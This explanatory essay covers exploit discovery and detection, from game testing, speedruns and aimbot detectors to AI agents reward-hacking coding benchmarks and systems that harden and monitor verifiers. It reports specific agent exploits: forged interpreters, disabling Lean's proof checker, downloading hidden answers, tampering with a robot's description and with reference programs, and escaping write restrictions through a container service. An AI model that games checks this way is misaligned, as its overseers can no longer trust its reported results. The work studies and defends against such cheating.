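Random search can rediscover simple tricks. In *Celeste Classic*, spikes kill only a player who is moving towards them, so a player can jump up through them, touch the floor and jump again. In *We Call This Controller Skip*, Cook, Charity and colleagues (2025) generated random lists of inputs for a practice version of the game and found this trick after a short series of runs.

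They caution that rediscovering a glitch is different from discovering a new one. To find another way across the spikes, the program would have to avoid the known trick, which is hard to define because players can vary its timing or add irrelevant button presses. Researchers also tend to restrict what their agents can do. One *Mario* competition let agents act 25 times a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second, so the agents could not perform tricks that depend on one exact frame.

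A tester also has to play well enough to reach the bugs. In *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022), researchers planted two performance bugs in CartPole, a simple balancing game, and ran each tester for 1,000 episodes. Their specially trained agent met at least one bug in a median of 984 of the 1,000 episodes, compared with 706 for an ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) agent. An agent that pressed buttons at random rarely found either bug because it lost too quickly. *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019) found that agents could compete with human testers in a test with 45 bugs across 12 levels.

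RL agents used as game testers don't know how a game is supposed to be played. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this helps them find exploits. However, they tend to find the same exploit repeatedly.

In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents at the game company Electronic Arts to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game *NHL 26*. In 20 separate training runs, nine agents settled on one kind of shot from the left and 11 on a backhand from the right. Ordinary training would probably have found no other way to score until someone fixed the goalkeeper.

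Their solution, called RAID, trains agents one after another and gives no reward for a goal that resembles an earlier agent's. Two goals count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions within two metres of each other. This is a crude answer to the problem Cook and colleagues raised, but in 48 hours RAID trained 30 agents, 19 of which found a sufficiently different strategy that scored at least 10% of the time. When the team first showed RAID's results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. Some agents scored without shooting, which the researchers hadn't anticipated when they wrote the code that recorded each strategy.

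RAID can't confirm that a repair has worked. Two searches with different random starting points found overlapping but different sets of strategies, so a search after the repair might miss a surviving exploit by chance. Rerunning the old agent doesn't help either, because a small change in the goalkeeper's behaviour can confuse the agent without removing the weakness. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that human testers still have to try the old exploit.

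### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Agent benchmarks are easier to search than most games because the tester can usually read the source code. BenchJack, which Wang and colleagues built around the coding agent Claude Code, works in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** It finds the scripts that run the benchmark, the code that gives the score, and every point at which something from the agent enters that code. It also lists all the tasks.
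2. **Flaw scan.** It goes through the eight classes of flaw and records the location, severity and affected tasks for each one it finds. Ordinary code-analysis tools help with simple cases, such as a function that executes text, but are less useful for errors of logic.
3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything, runs it, and improves it. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

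The last stage separates real exploits from mere suspicions, since a flaw that looks serious in the code may turn out to be unusable.

BenchJack's exploits passed almost every task in nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks differ too much for one exploit to cover them all, though BenchJack did break every task in AgentBench's database section. Most of the 219 flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of a benchmark, because one flaw that affects every task does more damage than dozens of flaws that each affect a single task.

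Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each of the ten benchmarks. When they reran the original exploits, almost none still worked. But when they ran BenchJack again to look for new exploits, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half in only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable. A builder who had tried only the old exploits would have thought nearly all ten benchmarks were fixed.

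Repeating the process worked much better on those four. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each of them, and none in WebArena and OSWorld. However, BenchJack was testing repairs made in response to its own attacks, so a different attacker might still have found exploits.

### Flaws that need a redesign

Wang and colleagues describe the flaws that survived patching as "design choices to be undone". If the agent's code runs in the same process as the verifier, any check the builder adds also runs there, and the agent's code may be able to change it, so the builder has to move the verifier, as with the SWE-bench flaw described earlier. But the type of flaw doesn't always predict whether patches will work. Wang and colleagues list poor isolation among SWE-bench Pro's main flaws too, yet three rounds of patches brought it below 10%.

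Sometimes the verifier can't check whether the agent did what the task asks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must overwrite a file several times, so that nobody can recover it, and then delete it. The verifier runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so it can only check that the file is gone, which would also be true after an ordinary deletion. Changing the tests alone can't fix this, so the builder must either give the verifier access to the disk or drop the task.

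### Separation followed by repeated attack and repair

Moving the verifier by hand for hundreds of tasks would be slow. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the move in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* and then searched for the remaining flaws.

The system first runs a known correct solution in a temporary container, records which files it changes, and uses them to make a list of expected outputs. When an agent finishes a task, the system copies only the listed files to a fresh container that holds the verifier. The initial list is broad and usually includes the agent's whole working folder.

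The next step is a loop of attack and repair. For Terminal-Bench, both the attacker and the repairer use GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those the researchers later used to test the result. The attacker can read the verifier's code and has three attempts per round to get full marks without doing the task. If it succeeds, another model checks whether it cheated. The repairer can then change the verifier, the agent's workspace or the list of outputs, and the attacker starts again on the new version. The loop lasts at most 15 rounds.

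The easiest way to stop every exploit is to reject every answer, so each repair has to pass three checks:

- **Review.** A reviewer rejects repairs that remove real tests or change what the task requires.
- **Replay.** Every stored honest solution must still pass.
- **Fresh solution.** A model that hasn't seen the verifier's code or the stored solutions attempts the original task and must pass.

In one task, the agent had to write a command-line program that classifies images. All 11 stored solutions passed under a proposed repair, but a fresh solution failed because it needed a file that the repairer had removed from the list. The repairer put the file back and kept its new defences, and the revised repair passed all three checks.

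Honest attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 91.2% of the time after the loop with all three checks, 87.6% without the replay, and 71.2% with no checks. Removing only the review or only the fresh solution made no real difference to honest success, so the evidence for those two is weaker. However, checking against a single stored solution can miss a repair that blocks honest work. The earlier system of Zhong and colleagues checked repairs to KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast graphics-processor programs, against only one honest solution, which did not submit its code in the standard way. The repairer blocked the standard way without anyone noticing, and the final verifier rejected every honest attempt in the researchers' test until they had the defences relaxed.

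### Secrecy, separation and repeated search

To test the repaired verifiers, Zeng and colleagues told stronger models to cheat on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, with three attempts at each task in each condition. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Share of attempts that succeed | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, with no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
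| Cheating, with eight published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Cheating, with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Much of the apparent safety comes from keeping the code secret. After separation, Opus 5 cheated successfully against the same verifier in 30.1% of attempts without the code and 96.1% with it. The gap was larger on KernelBench, where, after the loop, Opus 5 never succeeded without the code but succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with it.

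Keeping the verifier's code secret helps while it stays secret, but many benchmarks publish their code, and an agent in training can learn about a hidden verifier from thousands of scores. The 63.1% figure is more relevant for a public benchmark. Opus 5 with the code could still cheat on 71.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts.

Separation is most effective against published exploits, cutting their success from 95.4% to 18.3%. The eight exploits tamper with the machine that runs the verifier, for example by replacing the Python interpreter with a script that writes a passing score. After separation, the fake interpreter stays on the agent's machine. But separation hardly affects an attacker who can read the tests, because they can submit an allowed file that passes the tests without doing the task.

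Repeated rounds of search and repair fix some of those remaining flaws. With the code visible, Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 72.9% after five, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after 15. It was still falling slowly when the loop ended. When the attacker inside the loop could not see the code, the final rate was still 91.2%.

The loop doesn't replace separation either. When the loop was run without separation, Opus 5 succeeded in 92.8% of attempts with the code and 82.0% with the published exploits. A builder should therefore do both, starting with separation.

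Luna could solve every task in this test, at least with a reference solution to help it. Agents often cheat most on tasks they can't solve, and the loop is least useful there. If no available model can solve a task, the fresh solution always fails, so the loop can never accept a repair.

### Repair after a batch of attacks or after each one

Zeng and colleagues tested whether it is more efficient to collect many attacks and repair everything at once. They attacked the separated version of each task up to 45 times, collected up to 15 successful attacks, and made one repair. The loop can also make at most 15 × 3 = 45 attacks, so the two methods had the same attack limit.

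| Claude Opus 5 | Cheating without the code | Cheating with the code | Honest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repair, with checks | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| One repair, without checks | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Repair after each successful attack, with checks | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

It is fairer to compare the loop's 63.1% with 83.3%, which favours the loop by 20 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues emphasise the comparison with 72.5%, but the single repair that reached 72.5% also rejected many honest solutions.

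The loop probably does better because some exploits become visible or worthwhile only after the builder has closed an easier one, much as Electronic Arts' first 20 agents kept finding the same two shots. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fix a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The attacker first replaced the tests. When the repairer added protected tests, the attacker disabled the function that compares numbers. The repairer wrote a new comparison function, and the attacker overwrote that too. Later attacks invented answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. The batch method also added protected tests, but it never revealed that the comparison function was vulnerable. Opus 5 then beat the batch version in all three attempts with the code visible, and failed in all three attempts against the loop's version.

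Zeng and colleagues estimate that the loop costs about $1.45 per task in recorded model calls, compared with $0.24 for the batch method. Some of the loop's advantage may therefore come from extra work on repairs rather than from the order of the steps. Still, $1.45 is cheap for a task that developers might use in thousands of training runs. With a very large collection, a builder could use the batch method on every task and save the full loop for the most important ones.

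### When to stop searching

The search on one KernelBench task, which asks for a faster program to calculate averages, ended after five repairs. The attacker first overwrote the correct answers with zeros and submitted zeros. After the first repair, it read the correct answers from a file, and after the second, it altered the program that produced them. After the third, it gave correct results during the accuracy tests and zeros, which are faster to produce, during the speed test. The fourth repair added answer checks to the speed test, so the attacker calculated the result once and reused it, which worked because the input never changed. The fifth repair supplied a new input each time. The next three attacks failed, and the loop stopped.

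Zeng and colleagues use roughly this rule throughout. The loop stops after three failed attacks in a round, provided that it has accepted at least one repair and no earlier attempt on the same version has reached the target score. Three is a small number. If an attacker succeeds in a fraction *p* of independent attempts, the chance of three failures in a row is

(1 − *p*)³.

An exploit that works one time in five has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of failing three times in a row, so the loop would miss it about half the time. Ruling out a success rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

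More attempts don't help if the attacker never tries the right approach. Zhong and colleagues ran one version of their loop on KernelBench without showing the attacker the verifier's code or sharing repairs between tasks. The loop classified the verifier as robust in the second round, but Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated successfully in 61% of attempts, the same rate as before any repairs.

In another KernelBench task, the score depended on how much faster the submitted program ran than a reference program. An attacker who could read the code found the reference program in memory and made it do extra work, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this exploit, so the task would have counted as safe under the 29-attempt rule.

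Builders should therefore use the strongest attacker model they can get, show it the code, and add a second model from another developer, which may find different exploits. A reasonable rule is to stop after each model has failed 29 times in a row on the final version. Builders should also try to adapt every old exploit to that version, since a script may fail only because a file has moved.

When an attacker finds no exploits, a builder can use planted flaws to judge how far to trust that result. The game-testing researchers knew how many bugs their agents had missed because they knew which bugs were there. A builder can likewise hide, say, 20 flaws in copies of the tasks and count how many the attacker finds. If it finds only ten, its failure to exploit the real version is weak evidence that the version is secure.

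Even with these precautions, a search that finds nothing shows only that this searcher found no exploit with the attempts and information it had. The builder should publish those details with the result and search again when a stronger model becomes available. Speedrunners have learned that a game with no known glitch may still have one. In TASVideos' *How the people seek for the glitches that corrupts memory?*, one member suggests that almost every game may have a memory-corruption glitch, and that the games known for them are the ones enough people have searched.

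## Detecting exploits from records of play

Even a careful search misses some exploits, so the builder also has to catch agents that use them. A detector can only use recorded data, and a final score leaves out almost all the information needed to identify an exploit.

### Replay files and input files

In many shooters, the server writes a replay file (called a demo in *Counter-Strike*) during each match. For every tick, the smallest unit of time in the game, the file stores each player's position and view direction, along with events such as shots and kills. Cheaters can't alter the file from their own machines because the server writes it, and analysing it after the match doesn't slow the game down.

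A replay file doesn't record everything that happens in a match. Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues (2026) note in *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection using Deep learning* that professional *Counter-Strike* matches tend to run at 128 ticks a second, but servers usually save only 32 or 64 of them to limit bandwidth. An aimbot can snap to its target within a few ticks, so a coarse recording may obscure the movement that would reveal it. The file also doesn't show what was on the player's screen or what other programs were running.

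The input file of a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) stores no results at all, only button presses. One example is *HappyLee & Asumeh's Arcade Vs. Super Mario Bros. in 10:00.648* (HappyLee and Asumeh, 2026), a run of the arcade version of the game. The submission gives the emulator and its version, a hash of the game file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file), the settings of the arcade machine's switches, and the starting point, which is the moment the power comes on. It also gives a length of 36,098 frames. At about 60.0985 frames a second, that is

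36,098 ÷ 60.0985 = 600.648 seconds,

or 10:00.648, as in the title. Anyone who doubts the time can download the inputs and run them.

A recording of a run's inputs is much stronger evidence than a video, because nobody has to trust the author. But it proves only that the inputs finish the game in the stated time, not that a person could press them, which is why leaderboards for live runs use video instead.

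Replaying recorded inputs works only if nothing changes between runs. A team of speedrunners built TASBot, a device that sends recorded inputs to a real console through its controller ports. Some of its live performances failed because crossed wires caused slight electromagnetic interference. After one wrong input, the thousands of remaining button presses no longer match what is happening in the game.

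### When an agent's run can be replayed

A builder can replay an agent's run exactly if the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always have the same effects. Many simulators allow this if the builder records the agent's actions, the software version, the starting state and the random seed (the number from which a program generates its apparently random choices).

A language-model agent usually acts differently on each run, so the builder should replay the commands from its first run instead of having the model generate new ones.

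Even then, the commands may not do the same thing twice. A program might read the clock, two processes might finish in a different order, or a website might have changed overnight. These small differences add up. If each of 200 commands has a 99% chance of giving the same result as before, the chance that all of them do is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

For network traffic, the usual remedy is to save every response during the original run and feed the saved copies back during the replay. This works until a replayed command makes a request that wasn't made in the original run.

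If the whole run can't be replayed, the builder can still keep the submitted files and score them again. This at least confirms that the score belongs to the submission, provided the verifier's result doesn't depend on chance, as a language model judge's often does.

Replaying a run doesn't show that its score was honest, because an exploit replays just as well as a real solution. The exploit in the race against Koopa the Quick, for example, gives a time of 0'00"00 on every replay. To tell an exploit from a real solution, the builder needs a record of how the score came about.

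### BenchShield's records

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, describe a system that collects this kind of record on the host, the machine that runs the agent's container and the scoring. It treats each run as a fixed sequence of stages: setup, the agent's work, the handover of its files, the scoring, the collection of the score, and the release of any feedback. It logs the events that could affect the score:

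- a file or other resource becomes visible to the agent;
- the agent changes or takes control of something;
- a submitted file crosses to the scoring side;
- the scoring begins, with a particular set of inputs;
- the system reads the score from a particular place;
- logs or feedback go back to the agent.

Each stage has its rules. For example, the score has to come from the verifier's own output, and a crash has to count as a failure. The system checks each event against these rules as it arrives. Language models then examine questions the rules can't settle, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers. Each model receives only the evidence for its own question, and none can change the log.

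There are four possible verdicts. *Checked* means the run passed. *VectorExposed* means the task has a flaw but nothing suggests the agent used it. *AgentViolation* means the agent used or tried to use a forbidden route. *Inconclusive* means the evidence is missing or contradictory.

At the end of a run, BenchShield seals the evidence into a bundle. It calculates the rule-based part of the verdict from the bundle alone, so the result is the same each time, much as a tool-assisted speedrun plays back the same way each time. Researchers can therefore apply an improved rule to old runs without running the agents again.

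The host's recorder can't capture the agent's commands because they run inside the container, so BenchShield takes them from the messages between the agent and its tools. The host records therefore supplement the transcript.

### 456 labelled trajectories

To study how exploits unfold, Zheng and colleagues selected 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public runs on the benchmarks Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. Three people labelled each trajectory independently and then resolved their disagreements. They found reward hacking in 314 trajectories, or 69%. The collection includes exploits that someone had deliberately elicited, so the 69% isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat.

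The median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents usually did some legitimate work beforehand. A detector that checks only the opening moves, or only the final answer, would miss most of what happened.

Many exploits also took several steps. Typically, an agent first gained control of a file that the scoring relied on, then either used it to supply the score or caused a failure that the scoring counted as a pass. Neither step necessarily looks like cheating on its own, so the log has to record the order of the steps.

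### 96% with host records, 36% without

The researchers then tested BenchShield's verdicts on 60 tasks, planning three runs of each. They excluded 36 of the 180 planned runs because limitations in the original task files made them impossible.

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reference solution | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a flawed task | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
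| Replay of a known exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 144 | 121 | 5 | 18 |

BenchShield's headline accuracy of 96% means that 121 of its 126 verdicts were correct. Counting the 18 runs without a verdict as failures would lower the accuracy to 84%, but leaving them out is reasonable for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person. More important, none of the 60 exploits received the verdict *Checked*.

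For comparison, the researchers gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the final result, and asked whether the run was reward hacking. The model was right 36% of the time. It missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

The gap between 96% and 36% probably exaggerates the value of host records. The transcript test used a separate sample, and its detector had to answer every time. Missing information alone would normally push a detector's score towards the 50% expected from guessing. The transcript detector scored well below that, so the model's criteria for reward hacking may also have differed from the annotators'. Still, a transcript does omit some of the decisive facts, such as which files entered the scoring and where the score came from.

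Checking the rules takes less than two minutes per run and needs no language model, so a benchmark could do it for every submission. The full process costs $5 to $10 per run, most of it for the models that examine the evidence.

BenchShield can also read a task's files before any agent runs. This way, it recovered 77% to 100% of the complete exploit routes that the annotators had found, depending on the benchmark, while BenchJack recovered 23% to 94%. But BenchJack was at a disadvantage because the team had switched off the stage in which it builds working exploits.

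### Two exploits that passed a separate verifier

Two of the recorded exploits, both from Terminal-Bench 3, earned full marks from a verifier that ran in its own environment.

In one task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean has a small core program, called the kernel, that checks every proof. The agent edited the proof file to switch on a debugging option that skips this check, then supplied something that wasn't a proof. The verifier applied the agent's changes to a clean copy and rebuilt the project from scratch, as it should. But the option was inside the one file the agent was allowed to submit, so the rebuilt project skipped the check too.

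The underlying mistake was to let the submission configure the program that evaluated it. Zheng and colleagues point out that rejecting any file that mentions this option would address only one symptom.

In the other task, the agent had to work out which records in a telephone company's messy billing data belonged to the same customer. It found the benchmark's public code repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Its submission passed all ten tests. Another agent solved the task honestly and also got full marks. A correct list of customers looks the same however the agent got it, so the verifier can't distinguish the two submissions, and detecting the exploit requires the record of the download.

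Sometimes an agent's actions all look harmless, and the exploit is in the program it writes. In a robotics task, an agent had to write a program to make a two-legged robot walk, jump and run. In the log, the agent wrote only to its own files. But when the verifier ran the program, the program changed the verifier's description of the robot so that its parts weighed almost nothing, which made nearly any movement pass. One of BenchShield's language models caught this by reading the program and its edit history. In one revision, the agent had fixed a bug that kept the tampering code from finding the robot's description during scoring, so the tampering is unlikely to have been an accident.

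An agent can also find an exploit when nothing in the task's files looks suspicious. In a task based on the game *Civilization VI*, an agent didn't have permission to write to the results folder. It discovered that the program managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password, and used that program to put its answer in the folder. The verifier later rejected the answer. A review of the task would not have revealed this route, because the program was part of the underlying system and appeared nowhere in the task.

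### What each isolation measure leaves behind

Zheng and colleagues also checked which recorded exploits each of six common protections would have blocked on its own. They counted a task as fixed for one kind of violation only if the protection blocked every recorded exploit of that kind.

| Protection | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environment for the verifier | 82% to 95% of exposed tasks, for each of four violations: reading protected files, tampering, submitting undeclared files and forging the score | Exploits inside the permitted submission; answers available through the web or the task's own services |
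| Scoring files hidden until the agent finishes | Most of the reading that a separate environment prevents | Undeclared files and forged scores |
| Read-only task files | About a third of the tampering | Altered software packages, changes made through a running service, and the submission itself |
| Agent account with fewer rights | About half of the reading and tampering | The other half, plus undeclared files and forged scores |
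| Tighter limits on what programs can ask of the operating system | 2% | Nearly everything |
| No outgoing network connection | 2% | Nearly everything |

None of the six fixed verifiers that count crashes or malformed output as success, or tests that accept work that doesn't do the task. Both problems lie in how the verifier interprets a result. Starting each attempt in a fresh environment and limiting its computing resources removed none of the recorded exploits.

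The result for the network is surprisingly low, given how many coding agents look up answers. Most exploits in this collection were local, and the result would probably be higher for a benchmark whose solutions are easy to find online.

### Limits on what is possible

The simplest detector rejects results that nobody could have achieved. For this it needs to know the limit, and speedrunners have worked theirs out very precisely for *Super Mario Bros.*

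The best human time, 4:54.299, is two frames slower than the best TAS under the same rules, as Velasco reported in *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (2026). Someone forging a new record would therefore have only two possible times to choose from, because anything faster would beat a run optimised frame by frame with machine assistance. In a less thoroughly studied game, where the best TAS might be a minute ahead of the best human, a forger would have far more times to choose from.

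The limit depends on the rules. Another TAS finishes in 4:54.032, about 14 frames faster, by pressing left and right at the same time. An unmodified controller can't do this, and the rules for live runs forbid it. A live run of 4:54.100 would therefore be possible in the game but not with an ordinary controller, and a moderator would know to check for left and right pressed together.

The game also moves on from a completed level only once every 21 frames, or about 0.35 seconds, so the time for each level before the last is always a multiple of 21 frames. If a recording shows one of these levels ending at any other moment, someone has probably edited the video or altered the game.

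The fastest known time isn't necessarily the fastest possible. In 2019, a new tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) beat the previous best under these rules by one frame. A live run in 2018 that was one frame faster than the known limit could therefore have been a discovery rather than a fake, so breaking a limit like this should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

Limits from physics are firmer. The earlier check on matrix multiplication used only the number of operations, but moving data takes time as well. If a program must perform *W* operations and move *B* bytes of data, on a processor that manages *P* operations and *M* bytes a second, it needs at least

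max(*W*/*P*, *B*/*M*) seconds.

Suppose the task is to add two lists of a billion four-byte numbers each. At 100 trillion operations a second, the arithmetic takes 0.01 milliseconds. But the program also has to read 8 gigabytes and write 4, which takes 4 milliseconds at 3 trillion bytes a second. Builders should calculate both times, because a check based on arithmetic alone would accept a reported time of 0.1 milliseconds, which is too short to read and write the data.

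They should also apply the limit to actual times, not just ratios. The KernelBench exploit with a reported speed-up of 93,862 times worked by slowing down the reference program, so the agent's own program didn't need to run impossibly fast. Comparing the reference program's measured time with its usual time would have caught the exploit.

The same idea works for tasks that don't reward speed. In one of BenchShield's cases, an agent had to run a small language model on mathematics problems and report the model's answers. The agent instead assembled the results from the answer key without running the model. Even a small model takes some time to produce each answer, so a record of which programs ran, and for how long, should be enough to flag a run like this.

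### Sudden jumps in stored state

Many exploits stay within every known limit but still leave odd traces in a program's memory. In April 2024, the post *Speedrun ruiner research idea* proposed a tool that would detect glitches in any game by watching its memory, like a cheat program in reverse. It argued that a tool that could stop speedrunners in general would probably also work well for reinforcement learning (RL) with AI systems short of superintelligence. Speedrunners are clever and persistent, and in both settings the tool has to distinguish playing very well from breaking the game.

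The post includes a rule for scoring such a tool on a given game:

- If the tool makes the game unplayable, the score is −1.
- For blocking a glitch, it gains 10 times the glitch's importance.
- For blocking clever but legitimate play, it loses 5 times the benefit of that play.
- If it slows the game down, the score is multiplied by the proportion of frames dropped.
- If it needs clean runs as training data, it loses 2 × (hours people spend making those runs) ÷ (hours people need to find the glitch).

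The rule for slow games seems to be a mistake, because it multiplies a tool's score by zero if the tool drops no frames. The intended multiplier is presumably the proportion of frames *kept*. The weights also penalize blocking honest play less than most anti-cheat teams would. A tool that blocked one glitch and two equally important pieces of honest play would break even.

The author had thought of the idea 20 minutes earlier and gave an 80% chance that it was worth doing at all, a 25% chance that someone could build a general tool, and a 50% chance that the methods would transfer well to modern RL. If the last figure assumes that the tool exists, the chance that someone builds it and the methods transfer well is 12.5%. The author later added that this was just another low-effort measure to include in a monitoring system, and "not a panacea".

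One reader objected that the tool seemed impossible. The author replied that it could find where a game stores the player's position and watch for sudden changes, then do the same for the score and the inventory. It would have to find these locations automatically in every game. The author conceded that anyone could design a game to defeat the tool, but argued that it only needs to be hard for an agent to defeat in an ordinary game.

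Another reader questioned whether the tool was needed, given reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements train a model. If this method can teach a system to recognise fuzzy categories such as "glitch", the reader argued, developers should use it on the agent directly, and the tool only makes that cheaper. If it can't, the tool won't work either. The author accepted that this might be right, but suggested that the tool might have different strengths and weaknesses and so be worth adding anyway. I think lower cost is reason enough to add it, since cost often decides whether anyone monitors a run at all.

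A third objection concerned AI systems too powerful for people to stop. The reader argued that such a system might permanently forbid something that looks like a glitch in human values but turns out to be what people want, such as a virtual world that provides impossibly good experiences. The author replied that the proposal was not meant for systems that powerful.

The basic check would catch some of the glitches described earlier, such as crossing between parallel universes in *Super Mario 64*, which moves the player about 262,144 units in a single frame. But legitimate play also includes sudden changes in position, such as when Mario uses a warp zone, so the tool needs a list of permitted changes or enough clean runs to learn one.

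A check for jumps would also miss exploits like the one in *CoastRunners*, where the boat moved smoothly around its lagoon and collected the normal number of points for each target.

For coding agents, the equivalent is a result that changes without a plausible cause. With the SWE-bench configuration file, every failing test passes even though the faulty code is unchanged. A detector could compare the test results with the code after each run, without needing to know how the exploit works.

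### From view angles to a verdict

An aimbot that sends legal inputs may break no limit and cause no jump in stored state. A detector then has to learn what cheating looks like over many examples. Zhang, Sun and Qian (2026), in *XGUARDIAN*, present a detector of this kind that needs only the direction in which each player is looking. It works like this:

1. It reads two angles from the replay file for every tick: pitch, which is up and down, and yaw, which is left and right. Every first-person shooter has to keep track of these in some form.
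2. For each kill, it cuts out a window of 96 ticks, or about 1.5 seconds. An average kill in *Counter-Strike 2* takes about half a second, so this covers the aiming as well as the shooting.
3. It converts the angles into points on a flat screen. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the horizontal position is (yaw + 180) ÷ 360 × 1,920, so turning by 3 degrees moves the point 16 pixels.
4. From these points it calculates the crosshair's speed and acceleration in each direction, and how sharply its path turns.
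5. A neural network examines the window in overlapping slices of six ticks, 91 slices in all, and rates how much each one resembles cheating.
6. The system averages the ratings over all the player's kills in the match. A random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, then gives a yes or no.

It also marks the moments and movements that contributed most to the verdict, so that a reviewer knows where to look.

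XGuardian analyzes only kills because players spend most of a match outside combat, when their aim is little evidence of whether they are cheating. A cheater could also easily confuse a detector that analyzed shooting by firing random shots, but can't avoid kills without giving up most of the benefit of cheating.

Examining only kills misses cheaters who support their team without killing anyone, as well as those who pass hidden information to a teammate. Wallhacks are harder to detect than aimbots, but they can still be detected. In one case, the clue was that the crosshair barely moved before a kill, because the player already knew where the enemy would appear and waited.

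### How accurate XGuardian is

The gaming platform 5EPlay supplied the data, which covers 31,971 kills and 5,486 players, 350 of them cheaters. People checked every label. Zhang and colleagues report a recall of up to 90.7% with a false positive rate of 4.1%.

These figures come from the best of six ways of dividing the data, and the averages are 88.4% and 5.9%. The researchers also averaged each measure over cheaters and honest players in proportion to their numbers, so "recall" here is the share of all players that the system judged correctly. Since about 94% of the players were honest, a detector that never flagged anyone would have a "recall" of about 94%. The "false positive rate" in every row of the results equals one minus the averaged precision, rather than the share of honest players flagged. Precision is the share of a detector's verdicts that are right.

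The published figures are detailed enough to estimate what share of cheaters the system caught and what share of honest players it flagged. In the best division, it caught an estimated 100 of 108 cheaters (93%) and flagged an estimated 161 of 1,711 honest players (9%). In the division used for most of the experiments, it caught an estimated 96 of 127 cheaters (76%) and flagged an estimated 178 of 1,754 honest players (10%). The system is still useful for deciding whose matches to review, but a flag is much weaker grounds for accusing one player than the 4.1% figure suggests.

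It also affects the comparison with 5EPlay's existing anti-cheat, which had a recall of 47.5% and a false positive rate of 10.1%. If those are ordinary rates, XGuardian catches many more cheaters but flags about as many honest players.

XGuardian also caught 18 of 22 cheaters chosen because they resembled honest players, with movements within 10% of the honest average on at least one measure. This is encouraging, but none of the 22 was known to be trying to evade XGuardian.

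The system's share of correct judgements rose from about 80% to 89% when it was told how far into the match each kill occurred. Zhang and colleagues explain that some cheaters turn on their cheats only after falling behind.

### Other detectors that use server records

Two other recent detectors for *Counter-Strike* games also work from replay files. *AntiCheatPT* (Loo and colleagues, 2025) gives a neural network 44 facts about each tick, including the victim's position and the weapon. YAACS, by Dhinge and colleagues, evaluates whole fights and includes habits such as how often a player uses grenades, since aimbot users tend to neglect the rest of the game.

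| Detector | What it judges | Longest window | Cheating caught | Honest play flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGuardian | A player's whole match | 1.5 seconds per kill | About 76% | About 10% |
| AntiCheatPT | One kill | 4 seconds | 63.1% | 3.2% |
| YAACS | One fight | 1 second | 60.8% | 0.97% |

(The XGuardian row uses the estimates for the usual division of the data.)

The last two columns can't be used to rank the detectors, because a match contains many kills. If AntiCheatPT wrongly flags 3.2% of honest kills and its mistakes are independent, an honest player with 20 kills has a 48% chance (1 − 0.968²⁰) of being flagged at least once. Loo and colleagues therefore recommend judging several kills together, as XGuardian does.

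Dhinge and colleagues found that lengthening the window from 16 ticks to 128 reduced the share of honest fights their networks flagged from 2.26% to 0.97%. With a single tick, the networks never flagged anyone. A simple decision tree flagged more honest play, 2.68%, but also caught 92.5% of the cheating. The choice between the tree and the networks therefore depends on how an operator weighs a missed cheater against a false accusation.

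Even modest detectors may add to the defences already in use. Loo and colleagues checked a small sample of matches in which Valve, the maker of *Counter-Strike*, had banned at least one player. The bans were usually right, but Valve had caught only 24.7% of the cheaters in the sample.

### Choosing what to examine in an agent's run

XGuardian's focus on kills suggests a way to build similar detectors for agents. An agent can pad its transcript with harmless commands, just as a cheater can fire random shots, but it can't get a score without submitting something. A detector could start from the files the verifier scored and trace where each came from.

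A detector for AI agents would need to look back a long way. A second and a half of play is enough to cover a kill in a game, but the agents in BenchShield's collection typically first attempted an exploit with 40% of the run still to go, and had often prepared for it earlier. The detector would need the host's records as well as the transcript, since two agents can submit identical correct answers when only one of them did the work.

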